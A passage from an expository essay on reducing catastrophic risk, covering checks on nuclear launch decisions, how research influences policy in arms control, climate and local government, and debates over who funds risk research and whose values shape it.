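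That argument is much stronger for retaliation than for using nuclear weapons first. Since 2016 Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey have repeatedly proposed a law that would forbid a president to launch a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and authorised the strike. The law would not restrict retaliation for a nuclear attack. But it would weaken extended deterrence, because an adversary could hope that Congress would refuse to use nuclear weapons on an ally's behalf. A public vote could also warn the enemy and tempt it to attack first.

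Others would have a cabinet member confirm the order, which would be quicker. Its effect would depend on who that official was. Suppose a president wrongly orders a first strike in one crisis out of 100. An official who stops four out of five such orders reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. An official chosen for loyalty who stops one in ten reduces it only to 0.9 percent.

There is almost no direct evidence on how such a check would work in practice. In 1974, when President Nixon was close to resigning, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check unusual White House orders with him first. He evidently thought a second opinion was necessary, but no such order came, so the instruction was never tested. It also had doubtful legal force, and Nixon could have dismissed Schlesinger if he had learned of it.

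### More time and wider margins

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a nearby submarine may take much less. A president who wanted to launch missiles before an incoming attack destroyed them could have under ten minutes to decide. More time helps because people can check the warning. If checks had a 20 percent chance each minute of exposing a false alarm, about a third of false alarms would still look real after five minutes, but only about 1 percent after 20.

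Governments can gain time by giving up plans to launch on warning alone, by taking missiles off alert or by relying on submarines that can survive an attack. The false alarms described earlier support this, since officers recognised each one as false before anyone launched. But waiting risks losing land-based missiles. Taking missiles off alert also creates a danger in a crisis, when each side may hurry to get its missiles ready first. Submarines avoid much of this problem but are expensive.

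Time is less useful against a leader's mistaken beliefs about an enemy's intentions, because new information may not correct them. But time can give advisers a chance to argue. In October 1962 Kennedy at first leaned towards an air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. He chose a naval blockade only after several days of secret discussion, which he had because the Soviet Union did not yet know that the United States had found the missiles.

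McDermott proposes requiring leaders to use whatever time there is to complete a checklist before authorising a launch. They would have to consider other explanations for what they saw and say what they most wanted to protect. She recommends practising this beforehand, because people under time pressure tend to rely on quick, intuitive judgments. As evidence for checklists, she cites their use in American hospitals, which she credits with saving more than 100,000 lives a year. But hospitals repeat the same procedures often enough for staff to learn which steps prevent deaths, and nobody could refine a launch checklist that way.

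Safety margins protect against errors of judgment without requiring anyone to judge better. A government can set an emissions limit below the level at which scientists expect a threshold, or keep troops farther from a rival's border than seems necessary. But overconfident people tend to choose margins that are too small. The 80 percent ranges given by the finance executives described earlier contained the true value only 36 percent of the time. If the executives' errors followed a bell curve, those ranges needed to be about 2.7 times as wide.

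Planners could use records like that to correct their margins, but they have no such record for environmental thresholds or nuclear escalation. Margins also have drawbacks even when nothing goes wrong. A stricter emissions limit makes some energy more expensive, and troops stationed farther back take longer to reach an ally. Officials who have seen years pass without a disaster may decide the margin was unnecessary and use it up.

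### Would the most dangerous leaders accept any of this?

McDermott acknowledges that autocratic leaders most need help with their judgment but are the least likely to spend time on it. She hopes that a checklist would threaten such leaders less than a veto, because they would keep the final decision, but for the same reason it might not stop them. Carter would have passed most checklists, since on 11 April he asked each adviser's opinion, heard alternatives to the rescue and discussed what to do if it failed.

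A country can adopt stronger checks on its leaders while a cautious one is in office, before anyone knows whom the checks will restrain. A later leader may still replace the officials who enforce them, so this works best where courts and legislatures can resist. Other governments can also reduce the danger without the leader's consent, for example by putting their missiles on submarines, so that even an overconfident ruler has less reason to think that striking first would protect him from retaliation. But he has to believe that the submarines would survive, and his advisers may be afraid to tell him they would.

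The objection applies to democracies too. An American president faces almost as few formal constraints on the decision to launch nuclear weapons as a personalist ruler does. Congress could change that by law, but a president who wanted to keep the power could veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take two thirds of both houses.

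## Does the research reach decision-makers and change what they decide?

A study can lower the risk of a catastrophe only if somebody acts on it, and researchers find it hard to tell when that happens. Officials rarely record which studies they read, and governments would have adopted some of the recommended policies anyway. The best measurements of research's influence come from small matters such as tax letters. For nuclear weapons, climate change and AI, the evidence is mostly case histories, surveys and interviews.

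### Three ways to use research

In a 1979 article, the American sociologist Carol Weiss listed seven meanings of "using" research, which later writers usually reduce to three. In instrumental use, a study settles an official's choice, for example by showing which of two safeguards works. In conceptual use, research changes how an official sees a problem without pointing to a particular decision. For example, a regulator who understands Perrow's idea of tight coupling may ask different questions about every new plant. In symbolic use, an official cites research to justify a decision already made. A government that had already decided whether to enlarge its nuclear arsenal could cite Kroenig in favor or Sechser and Fuhrmann against.

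The value-of-information formula describes instrumental use. Weiss thought conceptual use was more common, because ideas reach an agency through colleagues, newspapers and training until nobody remembers where they came from. Officials who list the studies that influenced them will therefore leave out much of the influence. Half-true and outdated ideas also spread this way, which Weiss called "endarkenment". Instrumental use carries a similar danger, since central banks built scenarios on the climate damage estimate before it was retracted.

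The political scientist Peter Haas explained in 1992 why some groups of experts have more influence than others. He called such a group an epistemic community, meaning a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Haas expected these groups to matter most when a problem is new and technical, because officials are then unsure what their interests are and look for advice. He also suggested distinguishing them from lobbies by how they respond to evidence that undermines their beliefs about cause and effect. An epistemic community would withdraw from the debate, while a lobby would look for another argument.

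A government's agreement with experts is weak evidence that they influenced it. To show influence, a researcher needs evidence that officials thought differently before they received the advice, that they received it before deciding, and that they would probably have chosen something else without it. Timing alone can mislead. For example, the National Research Council's first volume on behaviour and nuclear war appeared in 1989, shortly before the superpowers agreed to deep cuts in their arsenals, but the Cold War was ending anyway.

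### How arms control became policy

Emanuel Adler's article, published alongside Haas's, traced the idea of nuclear arms control from American strategists to a treaty with the Soviet Union. In the late 1950s, Thomas Schelling and others at RAND, Harvard and MIT argued that negotiators should focus less on abolishing weapons and more on stability, so that neither side would gain by striking first. They thought enemies could share an interest in stability even if they otherwise distrusted each other.

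One surprising implication was that defending cities against missiles could be dangerous. Suppose a country could retaliate with 100 warheads after an attack, and its rival builds a defence that stops 80 percent of them. The rival now expects only 20 to arrive, so attacking looks less risky. To restore the old threat, the first country needs 500 surviving warheads, and the rival may respond with more missiles or a better defence. Both sides can avoid this race by agreeing not to build defences.

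After taking office in 1961, President Kennedy appointed several people from the strategists' circle, including Jerome Wiesner of MIT as his science adviser. Congress created an arms control agency the same year. On the American side, the ideas spread partly because people who already held them got jobs in government. This is good evidence that the ideas reached decision-makers, but Kennedy may have chosen these advisers because he already agreed with them.

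The Soviet side took longer to persuade. American and Soviet scientists met regularly from 1957 at the Pugwash conferences, which were private meetings on nuclear danger, and later in smaller groups. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued against missile defences. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the argument because he thought it was obviously right to defend one's people. Five years later, the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites.

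Adler concluded that the treaty became possible because Soviet leaders had come to accept much of the American reasoning. Their change of position after 1967 supports him. But the Americans had meanwhile begun building their own defences with better technology, so Moscow also had a reason to stop a race it might lose. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista later used Soviet sources to argue that contacts between scientists affected Moscow's decision. These sources are stronger evidence than the treaty itself, although scientists who took part in such contacts have reason to remember them as important.

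Even on the American side, the strategists' influence had limits. In a September 1967 speech, McNamara warned that missile defences would fuel an arms race, but also announced that the United States would build a small system. President Johnson was under pressure from Congress and the military to deploy something. The 1972 agreements left both countries free to put several warheads on each missile, which made a first strike more attractive. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences. Ideas can therefore shape policy for decades, yet policymakers may still set them aside when they conflict with domestic politics or a promising new weapon.

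### What governments leave in the IPCC's summaries

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives researchers a more regular route to governments. Hundreds of scientists assess the published research in long reports, and the lead authors draft a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then review the summary line by line at a meeting that lasts a week or more, and they must agree on every sentence by consensus. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the full report, but they can't make delegates keep a sentence. Delegates don't approve the full report line by line.

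The approval procedure cuts findings about governments' own actions the most. In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of a report on how to reduce emissions. The economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that they had removed almost 75 percent of the draft text on that subject. By his account, they kept only passages that no government found uncomfortable. Delegates also removed charts that grouped countries by income to show whose emissions were growing, because some feared the groupings would be used against their countries in treaty negotiations.

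Delegates also argue about physics, but a finding about ice sheets doesn't imply which country should pay. Statements about which treaties have worked may embarrass a government or weaken its position in negotiations, so a minister who reads only the summary can learn more about the danger than about why earlier attempts to reduce it failed.

The procedure also makes it hard for a government to dismiss the summary later, because it has approved every sentence. Anyone can still read the deleted material in the full report. Social science has also gained space since 2014. The 2022 report on reducing emissions had a new chapter on demand and social aspects, and delegates approved a statement that changes in demand could cut emissions from buildings, transport and other final uses by 40 to 70 percent by 2050, compared with baseline scenarios. But governments can approve a statement without changing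 policy. They have approved increasingly firm statements about warming since 1990, and emissions have continued to rise.

### What surveys and experiments have measured

In a survey that Paul Avey and Michael Desch published in 2014, more than 200 current and former senior American national security officials said they followed academic research and wanted knowledge of particular countries and problems from it. They found case studies and work on particular regions more useful than formal models and statistics, and many said the most technical research was of little use to them. Most of the people contacted did not reply, and those who did may have been friendlier to academics than their colleagues. The officials also reported what they think they use, which Weiss would expect to differ from what has influenced them.

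In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested the effects of research in two experiments with local leaders in Brazil. In the first, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then learn the result of a real trial by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average, they gave up tickets worth about 36 dollars and moved their estimates towards the result they saw. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

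The officials paid some attention to the quality of the evidence, but less than a statistician would. One trial had 10.9 times as many participants as another, so under simple assumptions its result should have counted 10.9 times as much relative to the officials' earlier beliefs. It counted only 1.8 times as much. Hjort and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officials trusted the small trial too much or the large one too little. In a similar experiment, Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found that policy professionals also paid too little attention to the margin of error, and that they responded more to good news about a programme than to bad news. The Brazilian officials did not favour good news, so that finding may not be general.

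The second Brazilian experiment tested whether research changed policy. Hjort and colleagues randomly invited about half of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Trials elsewhere had shown that such letters work. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32 percent of municipalities whose mayors were not invited were using reminders. Attending raised that share by about 10 percentage points.

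This result also shows how easily one can mistake agreement for influence. If attending the session raised use of reminders from about 32 to 42 percent, roughly three quarters of the attending mayors who used them would have done so anyway. A researcher doing a case study of any one of these mayors could have found that the mayor heard the evidence, believed it and followed it, but would usually have been wrong to credit the session. The experiment can estimate the share of mayors the session influenced but can't identify them, and the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 21 percentage points.

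Only 38 percent of the invited mayors attended, so an invitation raised use of the letters by about 4 percentage points on average. Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked just as well. The tax staff of mayors who attended also estimated the letters' effect more accurately, which suggests that the research spread within local government.

Governments don't always follow the results of their own trials. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, examined 73 trials in which 30 American cities tested changes to letters, emails and other messages with the help of a team of behavioural scientists. The team designed the trials with the city staff who would decide whether to adopt the changes, and presented the results to them, but the cities adopted the changes in only 27 percent of cases.

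| Trials | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| Tested change appeared to do harm | 25 percent |
| Positive result, not statistically significant | 25 percent |
| Positive and statistically significant result | 30 percent |
| City already sent a similar message | 67 percent |
| City created the message for the trial | 12 percent |

Whether a city adopted a change depended little on the strength of the evidence and very heavily on whether the change fit an existing routine. If the city already sent a letter every year, somebody only had to change the wording. If the letter was new, somebody had to arrange for the city to send it again, and usually nobody did. DellaVigna and colleagues calculated that the cities achieved only a third of the improvement they would have had from adopting every effective change. Asked why their cities had not adopted successful changes, staff said that more priority from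 their leaders would have helped most, and they rated money among the least important obstacles.

None of these experiments concerns a catastrophe. A mayor can change a letter cheaply, no adversary responds, and the extra revenue arrives within the year. A president who considers taking missiles off alert has no trials to consult and may never learn whether the decision helped. Research therefore probably has less influence on large decisions, but nobody has measured the difference. It could also have more influence, because a government may take more care over a nuclear decision than a city takes over a parking fine.

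The finding about routines may carry over better than the percentages. Williams and colleagues surveyed experts on nuclear risk, who expected the most benefit from a new communications network between nuclear-armed states. That network would require new equipment, staff and agreements, while adding accidents to the daily assessment at US Strategic Command would only change something analysts already do. If military headquarters resemble city halls in this respect, the change to the assessment is more likely to happen, even if the network would do more good.

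### What officials say about catastrophic risk

Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations, the European Commission, charities and companies. They held the interviews from late 2019 through 2020, some before the Covid-19 pandemic and others during it.

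The first of four themes was scepticism. Interviewees working on very different technologies thought that existing arrangements were inadequate and that governments would act only after a disaster. In late 2019 a government adviser predicted that governments would act on pandemics only after a disaster, just as American security policy had changed only after the September 2001 attacks. Some interviewees, especially those working on immediate problems, turned quickly to practical steps they could take by extending their existing work.

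The second theme, realism, covered the obstacles. Interviewees described governments that put their own citizens first, budgets that favour visible emergencies over prevention, and international agencies that compete for money. They didn't think power politics explained everything. One compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs", who have no time to think beyond the next task. A catastrophic risk can therefore drop off the agenda without anyone deciding to ignore it. Several interviewees distrusted grand designs for new institutions because they expected turf battles.

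But interviewees also thought that individuals could have influence, which was the third theme. One said they had persuaded a senior congressional aide to change a few words in a directive, which led to substantial spending on ethics research, although the member of Congress did not really care about the subject. If this account is accurate, it is a clear example of instrumental use. Another said that a finance ministry asked to pay for "preparedness" will want to know what the word means and what return the spending will bring, and that budget officials have no standard definition. Interviewees disagreed about the term "global catastrophic risk". One thought it scared senior leaders, who would respond better to "tail end risk mitigation".

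The fourth theme was governance outside government. Interviewees were more hopeful about professional standards, codes of conduct, research funders and investors than about new laws. They rarely proposed changes to their own institutions and seldom mentioned offices that represent future generations, a favourite idea among academics.

Nathan and Hyams acknowledge that 16 interviews can't show what policymakers in general think. They found interviewees through trusted contacts, who then suggested others, so people already interested in the subject were probably more likely to take part. People also tend to remember the occasions when they made a difference. The most useful result is the distinction between risks that governments neglect because nobody has time for them and risks they neglect because of military or economic competition. A well-informed adviser with a clear proposal may be enough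 for the first kind, but better information alone is unlikely to change much for the second.

### Who pays for the research

Research needs funding before it can reach decision-makers. In March 2025 the Pentagon announced it was ending its social science research, including the Minerva Research Initiative, which Defense Secretary Robert Gates had created in 2008 to help the military understand other societies. It cancelled 91 studies, on subjects such as migration and the effects of climate change, and expected to save more than $30 million in the first year. The Pentagon said it made the cuts to be fiscally responsible and to focus on activities critical to its mission.

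Evans, a philosopher who lost three Pentagon-funded projects, argues against the decision in *Save the Minerva Research Initiative*. One of the projects, Evans writes, examined how hopeful and alarming predictions about AI influence defence policy. According to the official notice, this work "no longer effectuates the program's goals or agency priorities", although the Pentagon also called AI a top priority. Evans adds that $30 million is trivial compared with overruns of tens of billions on single weapons projects. Evans also writes that Gates founded the programme because ignorance of other countries had led to damaging mistakes.

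The cut saves little compared with spending on weapons, but that doesn't show the research was worth its cost. By the value formula, that depends on whether the research changed decisions, and there is little evidence either way. A National Academies review in 2020 praised the quality of Minerva's research but recommended a much better strategy for getting it to the people who could use it. According to Evans, the programme then moved its yearly meeting close to the Pentagon, invited more officials and linked its researchers to military colleges. The Pentagon ended the programme before anyone could show whether these changes had worked. Much of the research also dealt with terrorism and other dangers well short of a catastrophe.

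The closure had precedents. In 1969 and 1973 Congress required Pentagon-funded basic research to have a direct connection to military needs. Much of the work moved to the National Science Foundation, which did not receive enough extra money to keep it going. Minerva had almost closed in 2020, when a senior official doubted the value of social science. Research on rare events needs decades of records, and a programme that may end whenever the leadership changes is poorly suited to keeping them.

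In a 2020 article, Indra Overland and Benjamin Sovacool examined 4.3 million research grants from 333 funders. They found that between 1990 and 2018 the natural and technical sciences received 8.7 times as much money for climate-related research as the social sciences. Research on the social science of reducing emissions received 0.12 percent of all research funding. Overland and Sovacool considered this a misallocation because many of the remaining obstacles are political and social.

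Social science could receive a small share of funding without being underfunded, because satellites, research ships and supercomputers cost far more than interviews. Whether it is underfunded depends on what the next million dollars would achieve in each field, which grant totals don't show. But the evaluations of climate policies described earlier cost little compared with the policies themselves, and if they helped governments choose even slightly better measures, the gains would probably pay for many such studies.

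Private donors have played a larger part in research on the risks of AI. One is Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to a footnote in the 2021 version of *Democratising Risk*, by December 2021 the foundation had given 196 million dollars for work on potential risks from AI, 99 million for preventing pandemics, and 55 million to set up a research centre on security and emerging technology. These totals include technical research, and not all of the AI money was for work on catastrophes. Governments have since begun to pay for work on the social side too. In 2024 Britain offered 8.5 million pounds in grants for research on how societies can withstand the effects of AI.

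### Whose values are in the advice?

Cremer and Kemp object that much of the advice rests on values most people don't share. They argue in *Democratising Risk* that the best-known work on existential risk combines three beliefs: that total well-being should be as large as possible, that technology should eventually transform human beings into something better, and that effects on the distant future usually matter most. They call this the "techno-utopian approach".

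On this approach, a nuclear war that kills everyone and a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress both count as existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put these in the same category. They think it is risky to base policy for all of humanity on an unpopular view, though they don't claim that such a view must be wrong.

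The choice of moral values can determine the result of a calculation. Suppose a project would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, it saves 8,000 lives on average. If 10^16 future people count too, which is a low estimate in this literature, it saves 10 billion, more than the number of people alive today. An official who sees only the final figure would not know that nearly all of it comes from a moral assumption.

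Cremer and Kemp say that ideas about existential risk already reach governments. A report by the UN secretary-general mentions the subject, and a London think tank has passed advice from leading scholars in the field to the British government. These examples show access, but by the standard that applies to arms control, to show influence they would need to identify a decision that the government would otherwise have made differently.

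They also warn of "response risk", the danger that a measure meant to prevent a catastrophe will itself cause harm. Their main example is emergency powers, which governments often keep after an emergency has passed. Fear of a sudden Soviet attack helped to justify giving one person the authority to launch American nuclear weapons, and fear of extinction could be used to justify much broader powers. They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had more emergency powers, even after adjusting for the severity of the disaster. The comparison is suggestive, but countries that give their leaders such powers may also have weaker institutions or poorer buildings.

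Some of the replies are strong. One reader of *Democratising Risk* called it poorly argued, because it often backed its claims with only a citation or two and left out the other side's answers. For example, Cremer and Kemp questioned why scholars would rather speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones than ban the dangerous ones, but did not give the case for that preference. The same reader pointed out that future generations can't vote, so more democracy would not automatically protect them. It might also fail to protect people in other countries, who would suffer a nuclear winter without having had any say in the war.

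Some advice also depends less on values than other advice does. Almost everyone wants to prevent false alarms from starting a nuclear war, whether they care most about people alive today or about the distant future. Cremer and Kemp accept a version of this point when they recommend that scholars study the causes of catastrophe and extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having, and state their moral assumptions openly. But the separation can't be complete, since a government has to weigh safety against liberty or growth when it chooses a policy.

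In 2021 they complained that the field's scholars hardly considered stopping dangerous technologies and treated progress as inevitable. That criticism fits less well now, because many researchers who worry about AI have since called for a pause or for an international agreement to slow it down. Slowing technology also carries response risk, since an agreement strict enough to work might require governments to monitor a great deal of private computing.

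Cremer also wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop the paper's publication because they feared that donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, would cut off funding. She did not know whether the fear was justified. Several funders replied publicly that it wasn't, and the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, offered to help pay for similar criticism. These replies are reassuring, but researchers who depend on a few donors may still avoid subjects they expect to be unwelcome, and funding records would not show the papers that went unwritten as a result.
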